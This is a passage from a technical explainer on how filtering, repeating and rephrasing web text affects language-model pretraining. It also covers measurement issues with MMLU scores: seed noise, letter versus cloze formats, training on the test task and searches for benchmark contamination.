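| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 56.9 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 52.9 |

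With the higher weight decay, ten epochs of filtered text gave a better model than one epoch of a less filtered dataset ten times as large. The advantage was even greater on MMLU. The model trained for ten epochs still scored 5.4 points lower on MMLU than one trained on fresh filtered text, but the MMLU scores appear to come from the runs with default weight decay, so a better setting would probably narrow the gap. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of epochs.

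Repetition works less well when the model is large relative to the number of training tokens. Fang and colleagues also expect that if text is much scarcer than compute, training for a few epochs on the more loosely filtered dataset will work better than training for many epochs on the strictly filtered one.

### A German test

Developers working in other languages run out of text much sooner. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, started from 496 million German web documents and trained classifiers for coherence, information value and educational quality. They then trained 350-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, repeating the smaller datasets as often as necessary. The last column shows the average score on MMLU and five other tests, all in German.

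| Training text | Different tokens | Epochs | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 billion | 1 | 27.1 | 34.4 |
| Coherent | 100 billion | 1 | 27.1 | 36.5 |
| Informative | 65 billion | 1.5 | 28.3 | 38.0 |
| Educational | 33 billion | 3.0 | 28.6 | 38.6 |
| Passed all three filters | 28 billion | 3.6 | 29.0 | 39.2 |
| Aleph Alpha's filtered dataset | 21 billion | 4.8 | 26.6 | 33.1 |

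The strictest of the three-filter datasets, which kept about 5% of the documents, did best. When Aynetdinov and colleagues doubled the training run to 200 billion tokens, or 7.2 epochs, MMLU rose slightly to 29.3 and the average to 40.2. The model still scored higher than one trained on 200 billion tokens of fresh random text. For a one-billion-parameter model, the second 100 billion tokens added 2.1 points to the average, more than twice the gain for the smaller model.

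The last row shows the result for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company that had also filtered this web text. Repeating its selection produced a worse model than using random pages did. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models that rated the company's documents. Repetition makes a filter's mistakes more harmful, because the model trains on the same poorly chosen pages five times.

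The evidence for MMLU is weak. The best filter raised the MMLU score by 1.9 points, and all the MMLU scores were close to chance, while the ARC-Easy score rose by more than nine points. The study also has no run that repeats the loosely filtered text, a comparison that a developer with more compute than text would want.

### Repeating some documents more than others

A filter with a fixed threshold gives every page it keeps the same weight, even those that barely pass, and discards pages that barely fail along with spam. A developer could instead repeat the best pages often, use average pages once and drop the worst.

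The copies already in DCLM-Baseline have a similar, unintended effect, but short runs on random samples hide it. To measure it, Fang and colleagues took a sample of 138 billion tokens in which they kept or dropped each group of near-copies as a whole, so that copies were as common as in the full dataset. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this sample scored 34.1 on CORE and 25.1 on MMLU, while one trained on an ordinary random sample scored 44.4 and 42.2. Short runs can therefore greatly overstate how well such a dataset would perform in a run that uses all of it.

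Pages with many copies make good training data. When Fang and colleagues kept only one copy of each document that had at least seven near-copies, they discarded over 96% of the documents and still got 45.8 on CORE and 40.0 on MMLU. Ranking documents by both the classifier's score and the number of copies, then keeping one copy of each top document, raised the scores to 46.1 on CORE and 46.0 on MMLU.

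That worked because there were 3.8 trillion tokens to choose from for a training run of 138 billion. In a repeat of the experiment with a smaller supply, training on only the best documents meant using each about three times. Using up to five copies of the very best documents and fewer copies of the others then scored slightly higher on CORE than repeating them all equally (41.2 against 40.4). The gain is small, but the method takes little extra work for a developer who already has the classifier's scores.

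A popular alternative is to save the best text for the end of training, but the evidence for it here is weak. Fang and colleagues got about the same scores whether they used DCLM-Baseline for the last 10% or 20% of training or mixed the same amount in throughout. In the German study, models trained on random text and then on the most strictly selected text never caught up with models trained only on the most strictly selected text.

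### Editing and rephrasing

A page can contain a good explanation surrounded by advertisements. Quality classifiers keep or drop the whole page, so some developers have a language model repair such pages.

For the method ProX, described in *Programming Every Example*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 models write short cleaning programs for a sample of pages, and trained a model with under two billion parameters to write such programs. The program first keeps or drops the whole document. If the document stays, the small model goes through it in chunks and writes commands to delete lines or replace strings, which a Python script carries out. Because the model mostly deletes text, it has little opportunity to introduce false facts.

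They trained 750-million-parameter models on about 26 billion tokens from RedPajama-V2, a lightly filtered web dataset:

| Training text | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.3 | 42.1 |
| After dropping documents | 29.4 | 43.5 |
| After dropping and editing | 29.4 | 44.6 |

Editing raised the average score but not the MMLU score, where the whole gain came from dropping documents. The MMLU scores were so close to guessing that a small benefit from editing could easily have gone unnoticed. ProX kept only 23% to 29% of the tokens, which makes it an odd remedy for a shortage of text. It is better thought of as a more precise filter. Zhou and colleagues estimate that cleaning 60 billion tokens with their smallest model took as much compute as training the 750-million-parameter model on another 12 billion tokens.

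Rephrasing goes further than filtering because it produces new text. NVIDIA's researchers had a language model rewrite the lowest-quality documents in Nemotron-CC once, to make them usable, and the highest-quality ones in five different styles, to get more training text from them. According to Mizrahi and colleagues, 1.9 trillion of the dataset's 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic. Training on Nemotron-CC without any further filter gave an MMLU score 6.2 points higher than training on the cleaned DataComp-LM pool. The two datasets also differ in cleaning and deduplication, so rephrasing may account for only part of the gain.

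Rephrasing text makes leaked questions harder to find. If a web page contains an MMLU question, five rewrites of the page could contain five different wordings of it, and a search for matching strings may miss them all. For this reason, Mizrahi and colleagues did not decontaminate Nemotron-CC.

A model shouldn't train only on rewritten text. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, found that mixtures of synthetic and natural text gave a lower loss than either alone, and that the best mix depended on the amount of compute. They did not measure MMLU scores.

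### The best retention rate rises with compute

Even when there is enough text for everyone, a large training run should use a looser filter than a small one. Mizrahi and colleagues used BETR, their filter that selects pages resembling test questions, to keep 3%, 10%, 30% or all of Nemotron-CC. They trained models of many sizes on each selection and fitted curves to the average score on their ten tests. Keeping 3% was best at 10²⁰ operations, 10% at around 10²², and 30% at 10²³. They summarize the trend as

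F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25,

where F is the percentage of tokens to keep and C is the number of training operations. Ten thousand times as much compute calls for a retention rate ten times as high. The formula gives 4% at 10²⁰ operations and 22% at 10²³, close to the best of the four rates they tried.

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal, Maini and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for models that match images with captions. They argued that developers need to know how much compute they will use before choosing a threshold. In one of their comparisons, a model trained on filtered data did worse than one trained on an unfiltered set ten times as large. They attributed this to repetition, since the smaller set became less useful as the model kept going over it. Mizrahi and colleagues found the same trend in language models trained on each page only once, so repetition can't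 be the only cause. Larger models probably have enough capacity to learn something from mediocre pages without forgetting the good ones.

A developer should be careful with the formula for two reasons. First, the percentages refer to text that had already been cleaned, so 10% of Nemotron-CC would be a far smaller share of the raw crawl. Second, the trend assumes that model size and training length grow together. When Mizrahi and colleagues kept the model size fixed and only trained for longer, the best rate rose much more slowly. This matters to anyone who trains a small model on trillions of tokens because small models are cheap to run.

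Finally, the formula gives impossible results at large compute budgets. The share of text to keep reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations and rises to 132% for the trillion-parameter model in the example, which needs 1.2 × 10²⁶. The formula is based on curves from models trained with at most about 10²² operations.

Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of Common Crawl text and also found that rankings changed with scale. The dataset with the lowest loss in small runs often lost its lead in their projections for larger ones. The exact scales at which they project one dataset to overtake another are unreliable, though, because one fitted curve implies that a large enough model could reach a loss of 0.05, which would mean predicting almost every word of a web page correctly.

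### *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*

Mohri and colleagues took this trend to its limit by asking which dataset would give the best model if compute were unlimited. In May 2026 they reported that it may be the raw crawl. Their paper's title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that methods relying on human judgment eventually lose to simple ones that use more compute.

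They couldn't train on all of Common Crawl, so they drew a random sample of 670 million tokens and applied five filters to it. Three were single rules and two were complete pipelines.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common words such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
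| RefinedWeb | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

Their models ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. For each combination of model and dataset, they increased the number of epochs and adjusted weight decay to find the lowest achievable loss. They measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written texts.

Filtering was clearly better for the smallest model. Even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 epochs of the raw sample, the model trained on unfiltered text showed no sign of overtaking those trained with the four looser filters. But at 330 million parameters and above, models trained on unfiltered text started out worse and then overtook those trained on any of the five filtered datasets. Larger models did so after fewer training tokens. A model with a billion parameters, trained on unfiltered text, reached the lowest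 loss, 3.37.

This is surprising because all three test sets are in English, and the English filter would have removed 72% of the raw sample. Because 14 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline may be far too few for a model of that size, Mohri and colleagues also tried 100 million, and it still did worse.

### Adding junk on purpose

To find out how much bad text a model can tolerate, they added two kinds of junk to the sample. For the first, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together into documents, which contain nothing to learn. For the second, they shuffled the words in other web pages.

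The 15-million-parameter model did worse with either random strings or shuffled pages in its training data. The harm from random strings shrank steadily as model size increased. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the real text eight to one. At that ratio, the model was still improving at 100 billion tokens.

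Shuffling a page doesn't change which words appear on it. If "parathyroid" and "calcium" keep appearing on the same pages, a model can learn that they are related, but not that one regulates the other. The only lasting harm was at the start of a document, where the model has too little text to predict whether the rest will be shuffled.

These results seem to contradict Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies, in which junk did great harm. Capacity and training time probably explain the difference, because more exposures recovered most of the loss in that experiment and Mohri and colleagues trained their models for many more epochs.

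They illustrate the role of capacity with a simple linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks at once. If it has room for r independent patterns, its lowest possible error is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise,

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the patterns, from strongest to weakest. A small model has to leave some out, and a strong pattern in the junk can displace a weaker one in the useful text. Once r is as large as the number of patterns, the sum is zero and the junk does no harm. Language models are far more complicated, so this is an illustration and not a proof that they work the same way.

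### The projection to 10³⁰ operations

The crossing point comes much later as the pool grows. At a billion parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text overtook the one trained on RefinedWeb's selection after about one epoch of the 670-million-token sample, three epochs of a 2-billion-token sample and ten epochs of a 10-billion-token sample. At 80 million parameters, the unfiltered model did not overtake the filtered one on the largest sample. With a larger pool, the model must therefore be larger before the filter becomes unnecessary.

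Mohri and colleagues extended this pattern to the full 240 trillion tokens, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four epochs. Under both assumptions, the crossing falls near 10³⁰ operations. They cite an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest training runs so far and a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

The agreement between the two projections is limited support for either, because they imply different models and start from the same measurements. With C = 6 × N × D, the first implies a model with 17 trillion parameters that reads the entire pool about 42 times, and the second implies 170 trillion parameters and four epochs. The measurements come from pools that differ in size by a factor of 15, and both projections extend them to a pool 24,000 times larger than the biggest one tested. The run in which a billion-parameter model needed ten epochs of 10 billion tokens took about 6 × 10²⁰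 operations, and the projected compute is more than a billion times greater. A slight bend in the trend would change the answer by several orders of magnitude.

Small random samples also contain few duplicates, while the full crawl contains an enormous number. Mohri and colleagues don't expect this to change their conclusion, but Fang's experiment with groups of near-copies gives some reason to doubt that. The projection also compares the raw crawl only with RefinedWeb's selection. It doesn't consider repeating good pages more often than bad ones, which would keep the useful parts of the discarded text without giving every page the same weight.

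### What this means for MMLU

Mohri and colleagues did not report MMLU scores for these models, which would almost certainly have been at chance. They tested the models on three easier benchmarks, including ARC-Easy, and found roughly the same trends with much more noise. Models trained on unfiltered text also eventually had the lowest loss on FineWeb-Edu, whose educational pages are closer to MMLU's subjects than ordinary web text is. But lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher test score. Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filters could raise accuracy on science questions while making models worse at predicting high-quality text.

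The paper's most direct evidence about MMLU is a count of web pages. Mohri and colleagues reasoned that a large model can ignore gibberish but will learn a false statement if enough pages repeat it. They searched Common Crawl for pages containing keywords from questions in four MMLU subjects, then had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported the correct answer, contradicted it, was merely related, or was unrelated. These are the average numbers of pages:

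| Subject | Support | Contradict | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Pages that support the correct answer outnumber those that contradict it by at least twelve to one. In medical genetics, 92% of the pages that take a position are right. A filter that kept 10% of the correct pages and 5% of the wrong ones would raise this to 96%, but it would also discard 90% of the correct pages. If the model has the capacity and compute to learn from all the pages, that loss outweighs the gain in accuracy.

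The count covers only four subjects, chosen partly because their rare keywords are easy to search for. Subjects with more widespread misconceptions, such as nutrition, might give different results. A page counted as supporting an answer could also be a copy of the MMLU question and its answer, which would raise the score without teaching the model the subject.

So current filters probably remove knowledge that would help on MMLU, but learning it from the unfiltered crawl takes too much compute to be practical yet. Mizrahi and colleagues used about 6 × 10²² operations for each of their largest models, and even at that scale the quality classifier clearly raised MMLU scores. Their curves for smaller models, with MMLU scored by the text of the answers, suggest that a developer needs about 5.2 times as much compute to match BETR on MMLU without a filter.

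## Measuring the effect on MMLU

Most claims about filters are based on a gap of a few MMLU points between two trained models. How much one can infer about the training text from that gap depends on the number of training runs, the number of test questions, and how the tester reads an answer from the model.

### A fair comparison

A data ablation measures the effect of the text only if nothing else changes. To compare FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu, a developer trains one model on each dataset, using the same architecture, tokenizer, learning rate and number of tokens. The developer then repeats both runs with new random seeds. A seed determines the model's initial parameters and the order of the documents, so runs that differ only in their seeds show how much scores vary by chance. Penedo and colleagues trained two models on each version of their data, using different seeds and different random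 samples of the text, and averaged the scores.

Even in a fair comparison, the size of the gain depends on the settings that both models share. Li and colleagues tested their fastText classifier at two learning rates, with weight decay adjusted to match. These are the MMLU scores of their 6.9-billion-parameter models:

| Learning rate | No classifier | With classifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 25.4% | 29.2% | 3.8 |
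| 0.001 | 25.5% | 38.3% | 12.8 |

The same filter added more than three times as many MMLU points at the higher learning rate as at the lower one. The comparison of positive examples appears to have used the lower rate, which may be why most of its scores were so close to chance.

The ranking of datasets seems to be more stable than the gaps between their scores. Li and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models with five combinations of learning rate and weight decay. On CORE, their average over 22 tests, DCLM-Baseline always beat RedPajama, an older open dataset, and RedPajama always beat C4. DCLM-Baseline's lead over RedPajama ranged from 3.0 to 5.3 points.

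### How large a gain has to be

A test contains only a sample of the questions its creators could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

A score of 37% on all 14,042 MMLU questions has a standard error of √(0.37 × 0.63 / 14,042) = 0.0041, or 0.4 percentage points. With the same score on 1,000 questions, it would be 1.5 points.

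The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is about 1.4 times that of a single model's score, or 0.6 points on the full test and 2.2 points on 1,000 questions. In practice it is usually somewhat smaller because both models answer the same questions. For example, if exactly one of the two models answers correctly on 30% of the questions, a 4-point gap on the full test has a standard error of about 0.5 points.

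This matters for FineWeb-Edu's gain from 33% to 37%, because Penedo and colleagues cut large tests to 1,000 questions. They don't say whether the limit applied to MMLU as a whole or to each of its 57 subjects. If it applied to the whole test, the gain is slightly less than two standard errors, which is borderline. If it applied to each subject, only Professional Law lost questions, and the gain is about seven standard errors. Messmer and colleagues later found a similar gain of 4.4 points in their own runs, so the gain is probably real either way.

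Adding test questions does not reduce the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a report on fine-tuning, rerunning one recipe with different seeds produced variation roughly twice as large as the sampling error. The best source for pretraining is *DataDecide* (2025), for which Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets with three seeds each. Among their billion-parameter models, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 points for some datasets on most tests.

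The following table combines both kinds of error. It shows the smallest gap between two models scoring near 37% that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, assuming the models' errors are independent.

| Standard deviation between seeds | One run per dataset, all questions | Three runs per dataset, all questions | One run per dataset, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1.8 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
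| 1 point | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 2 points | 5.7 | 3.4 | 7.0 |

With one training run per dataset, a developer can detect a gain of 2 or 3 points on MMLU if scores vary little between random seeds, but not if they vary by 2 points. A developer who tries ten filters and reports the best one needs a larger gap, because the highest of ten scores is partly due to luck.

MMLU was one of the less noisy tests in DataDecide, which suggests using the upper rows for small models. However, a test can also look stable because the models score near chance. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) reports that MMLU had some of the lowest seed-to-seed noise among the tests given to eight versions of a 410-million-parameter model, and explains that scores near chance vary less for purely mathematical reasons.

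This stability may disappear once a model starts to rise above chance. Li, Gardner and colleagues saw a ten-point gap between two 7-billion-parameter models trained on nearly the same text. Li and colleagues say they could not sufficiently explore variation between seeds. Gaps of less than about five points between single runs of this kind are therefore weak evidence.

### One question scored two ways

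The format of the test can matter more than either kind of error. In the letter format, the prompt for the MMLU question about the man whose blood calcium is low after thyroid surgery lists the four options, and the tester compares the probabilities of their letters. In the cloze format, the prompt omits the list, and the tester compares the probabilities of the answer texts, usually adjusting for length because longer texts are less probable.

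A small model might produce these numbers, which are invented for illustration:

| Option | Probability of the letter | Log-probability of the text | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) a branch of the costocervical trunk | 0.31 | −16.1 | −0.46 |
| (B) a branch of the external carotid artery | 0.25 | −14.0 | −0.36 |
| (C) a branch of the thyrocervical trunk | 0.23 | −11.9 | −0.34 |
| (D) a tributary of the internal jugular vein | 0.21 | −15.2 | −0.38 |

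The model wrongly picks A in the letter format but correctly picks C in the cloze format. It associates the correct artery with the symptoms but hasn't learned to connect an answer with its label. Small models are often strongly biased toward A, and a model that always answers A scores about 25% no matter how much medicine it has learned.

The cloze format favors common phrases, so a model may rank "external carotid artery" above other options simply because those words appeared more often in its training data. Options like "None of the above" also make little sense in this format, because the prompt doesn't show the other options.

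The cloze format still seems better for comparing datasets. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) reports that cloze scores varied less between seeds and improved much more steadily during training. On a measure of how consistently scores rise, cloze MMLU got 0.95 and the letter format 0.09. The same paper describes training a model similar to Llama 2 13B from scratch. Its letter-format score jumped after about 800 billion tokens and was higher than its cloze score from then on.

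### Why a larger model scored 11 points lower

The two formats explain an apparent contradiction between the FineWeb and DCLM papers. Penedo and colleagues trained a 1.71-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and it scored 37% on MMLU. Li and colleagues trained a model four times as large on 138 billion tokens of the same dataset, and it scored 26.3%. Even with fewer tokens, training the larger model took about 1.6 times as much compute, so one would expect it to score at least as well.

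Penedo and colleagues used LightEval, a testing program that scores the whole text of each answer. Li and colleagues used LLM Foundry, which scores only the letters. In an appendix, Li and colleagues ran both programs on the same models, without solved examples in the prompt. With LightEval, they reproduced the FineWeb scores, and billion-parameter models scored above chance. With LLM Foundry, all the models of that size scored about 25%, which is chance. The 26.3% therefore shows that the larger model could hardly use the letter format, but not how much it had learned.

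The appendix also gives reason to doubt the 13.5-point gap between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, which Li and colleagues measured in the letter format. The same two models scored about the same with LightEval, but the DCLM-Baseline model was still ahead by nearly 10 points with LLM Foundry. Most of DCLM-Baseline's advantage on MMLU may therefore have come from its model learning to answer with letters sooner.

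An equal score in LightEval doesn't prove equal knowledge, though. Three much stronger models, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, scored 43–44% in LightEval but 56–62% in LLM Foundry. Li and colleagues conclude that LightEval suits small models, while the letter format may distinguish better between larger ones. DCLM-Baseline also led by 7 points on CORE, which includes several tests where the model writes its own answer.

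### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies the same problem in published models. Training on the test task means using knowledge of how a test works to prepare a model, without necessarily using the test's questions. A developer might add instruction data to the pretraining text, rewrite documents as questions and answers, or choose training data by comparing test scores. Li and colleagues did the last of these when they chose their filter.

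They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and split them into those trained before and after November 2023. They then fitted the formula

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r,

where A is accuracy, C is training compute, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. Accuracy stays at chance until log C reaches c and then rises in a straight line with slope α. The coefficient θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. On MMLU, it was 7.3 points.

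To correct for differences in how much the models had practiced answering multiple-choice questions, they fine-tuned every model for three epochs on the same 100,000 questions, about 30 million tokens, from the training sets of other tests. The newer models' advantage then disappeared. At equal compute, they scored about 0.5 points below the older models, which was not a statistically significant difference. Older models improved far more than newer ones, which suggests that the newer models had already had this kind of practice. The correction changed a model's MMLU rank by 4.8 places on average, and one model's rank by 16 places.

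Another experiment compared older models with copies fine-tuned for one epoch. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU, slightly more than the gap between newer and older models. After both groups received the full correction, the gap between copies and originals was 0.6 points.

Leaked questions could also explain why newer models did better, so the researchers tested models on ARC and HellaSwag in two formats, cloze and lettered options. In the cloze format, which is standard for these tests, newer models had no significant advantage. With lettered options, they led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Memorized questions should have helped in both formats. On MMLU, the newer models' advantage almost disappeared in the cloze format.

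They conclude that, at equal training compute, newer models don't necessarily know more than older ones. This is surprising, since developers had presumably improved their training data in the meantime. But many newer models are small and trained on far more tokens than is efficient, which would normally make them worse than larger models trained with the same compute. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train, so better data may have made up the difference.

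The correction also works less well when the practice questions don't resemble the test. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the correction only reduced the newer models' advantage from 3.6 to 2.4 points. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed six wrong options from each question, the advantage fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

### How much of a filter's gain this could explain

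Penedo and colleagues scored the text of the answers rather than their letters, so better use of letters can't explain FineWeb-Edu's gain over FineWeb. They measured the gain on ARC with the same program. Practice with questions and answers might still help in the cloze format, but newer and older models differ little in that format, which suggests that it doesn't help much.

The DCLM classifier's positive examples are instructions and questions with answers, so it may well select pages that give a model practice for the test. At the higher learning rate, the classifier raised the letter-format score from 25.5% to 38.3%, a gain of 12.8 points. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got an average gain of 8.6 points from a short round of fine-tuning, and some older models rose from chance by ten points or more. Practice could therefore, in principle, account for most or all of the classifier's gain.

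The true share is probably smaller, because the classifier also raised CORE by 4.4 points in the same experiment. But two settings of the Bloom filter differed by 12 points on MMLU, and one of them apparently deleted answer options, so that difference looks very much like an effect of practice.

The amount of compute in these experiments makes the problem worse. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models began to score above chance on letter-format MMLU at around 10²² operations. The 7-billion-parameter runs of Li and colleagues used 5.7 × 10²¹ or 1.1 × 10²², just below or just above that point. If a model learns the format slightly earlier from one dataset than from another, the first dataset can appear ten points better. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 64,000 practice questions, scores began to rise above chance at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

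A developer can measure the effect by fine-tuning the filtered and unfiltered models on the same practice questions and comparing them again. Three passes over 30 million tokens take less than a thousandth of the compute needed to pretrain on 138 billion. If the gap disappears, the filtered model's advantage came mostly from familiarity with the question format. If it remains, filtering probably increased the model's knowledge, although leaked questions in the training data may also contribute, and fine-tuning doesn't correct for those.

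### What small runs can predict

Li and colleagues found correlations of 0.885 and 0.919 between small and large runs, which support choosing filters with small models, but less strongly than they seem to. They describe the figures as rank correlations, but they are Pearson's r, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Ten datasets of very different quality can give a high r even if the small runs put the best two in the wrong order. The correlations also leave out MMLU. The 1.4-billion-parameter models all scored about 25% on it in the letter format, so those scores can't predict how larger models will score on it.

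DataDecide tests the choice between datasets more directly. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, in 14 sizes from 4 million to a billion parameters, using 100 tokens per parameter. They then checked every pair of datasets to see whether the better one for a small model was also better for a billion-parameter model. With 150-million-parameter models, which need about 2% of the compute, this was true for around 80% of the 300 pairs, so about 60 pairs were in the wrong order. Eight methods that extrapolate from several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

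MMLU was one of the easier tests to predict, partly because its scores varied little between seeds. All these scores use the cloze format. Predictions from the smallest models improved when Magnusson and colleagues replaced accuracy with the average probability of the correct answer. For example, if better text raises the correct answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.24 while a wrong answer stays at 0.30, this measure improves even though accuracy doesn't change. With it, they could predict more than 80% of the MMLU comparisons using 0.01% of the compute of the large runs.

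The total probability of all the options, right and wrong, worked about as well for the smallest models. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total reflects whether a model was trained on text from the test's subject area. It therefore helps predict scores, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned which answer is right. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that general prediction loss correlates poorly with test scores, so it isn't a good substitute either.

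*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examines why some tests predict better than others. It defines signal as the difference between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), divided by their average. If models trained on different datasets score between 27% and 33%, with an average of 30%, the signal is 0.2. If one model's last checkpoints also average 30%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the noise is 0.01 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

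The ratio of signal to noise predicted fairly well which tests would rank datasets correctly (a correlation of 0.79), but neither signal nor noise did so alone. To check their measure of noise, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, varying the initial parameters in half of them and the data order in the other half. Tests that were noisy between checkpoints also tended to be noisy between these runs, so a developer can identify unreliable tests from saved checkpoints without any extra training. Averaging the last few checkpoints also made predictions more accurate.

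Even a high share of correct pairs doesn't guarantee a good choice. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), an audit of the DataDecide results, gives an example. If a small run puts the worst of 25 datasets first and ranks the rest perfectly, only 24 of the 300 pairs are wrong, so its pairwise accuracy is 92%. But a developer who trusts it will choose the worst dataset and lose 7.6 points of average accuracy. None of the smaller model sizes exceeded 89% pairwise accuracy. Sizes with higher pairwise accuracy tended to lead to better choices, though, so the measure is still useful.

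A developer also can't tell from a single small run whether one dataset will overtake another at a larger scale. Magnusson and colleagues often saw such crossovers, though they found them hard to distinguish from noise. Crossovers are a particular concern when choosing how much text to discard, because looser filters work better for larger training runs. A developer should therefore retest the two or three best candidates at a larger scale before paying for the final run.

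## Finding and removing benchmark questions in the training text

Fine-tuning on practice questions doesn't correct for leaked test questions, so a developer has to look for leaks in the training text. This is easy when a web page contains a question word for word, but much harder when the page words it differently. With a factual test like MMLU, it isn't always clear whether such a page is a leak.

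### One question, five searches

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched large collections of web text for questions from 24 tests. One MMLU question they found is about the likely result of "increasing the credit period from 30 to 60 days" after all competitors have done something similar. The correct option is "an increase in the average collection period", meaning that customers take longer to pay. A page in a crawl from early 2025 had the same sentence and options, followed by "Ans: A".

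The table below shows how five searches would handle that page and three invented cases:

- a copy with one added word, "from 30 days to 60 days";
- a rewording, which asks what happens to a firm if its whole industry starts giving customers two months to pay instead of one;
- two unrelated pages, one with the phrase "in response to a similar action taken by" and one with "all of our competitors, would likely result in", both of which also occur in the question.

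The percentages are for the question's single sentence of 25 words, without the options, and count each word as one token.

| Search | Exact copy | One added word | Rewording | Unrelated pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: any shared run of 13 words | found | found | missed | no alarm |
| Llama 3: share of tokens in shared runs of 8 | 100% | 76% | 0% | 64% |
| Infini-gram mini: share of 50-character strings found | 100% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
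| DataComp-LM: last sentence plus one option | found | missed | missed | no alarm |
| Embedding search, then a model as judge | found | probably found | probably found | probably no alarm |

For GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers converted all text to lower case, removed the punctuation and looked for shared runs of 8 to 13 words (n-grams), with the length depending on the test. A sentence of 25 words contains 13 overlapping runs of 13 words. The added word breaks six of them, but one intact run is enough for a match. Some questions are too short to contain a run of 13 words. Another MMLU question, "What type of meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich?", has only ten.

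Searching for shorter runs of matching words produces more false alarms. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from algebra. Two different questions each ask whether two statements are true, so both list the same four options, from "True, True" to "False, True". Counting the option letters, the options form a run of 12 words, so a search for runs of 10 flags the pair.

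For Llama 3, Meta's researchers instead measured the share of a question's tokens that belong to an 8-token run found anywhere in the training text (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The runs can come from different pages, which is why the two unrelated pages score nearly as high as the slightly edited copy. Many ordinary 8-token phrases will appear somewhere in trillions of tokens of training text.

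The report on the previous generation, *Llama 2* (2023), describes repeating the analysis with minimum match lengths of 10 to 50 tokens to limit such false alarms. The search also allowed up to four tokens to differ, but only by substitution. It could therefore match a page that replaced "60 days" with "45 days", but an added word would still have ended the match.

For GPT-4, OpenAI checked three random strings of 50 characters from each question. On the page with the added word, at least one of the three would match about nine times out of ten. Xu and colleagues check every 50-character string that starts at the beginning of a word. They call a question dirty if at least 80% of its strings occur in the text, and suspicious if 20% to 80% do. The added word breaks six of the credit question's 16 strings, which moves the question from dirty to suspicious. Their search is also case-sensitive,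 so it would miss a copy in capital letters that GPT-3's method would find.

Li and colleagues wrote a rule specifically for MMLU when they checked DCLM-Baseline. It flags a document that contains the last sentence of a question and at least one of its options, and then deletes the matching text. Looking only for the last sentence helps the rule find long medical cases, which websites often format differently. But many such cases end with a sentence like "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?", so the rule could flag an ordinary medical quiz that contains that sentence and the word "pneumonia". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule gives many false positives. It can also miss copies of short questions. The credit question is a single sentence, so one added word is enough to prevent a match.

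### Searching terabytes of text

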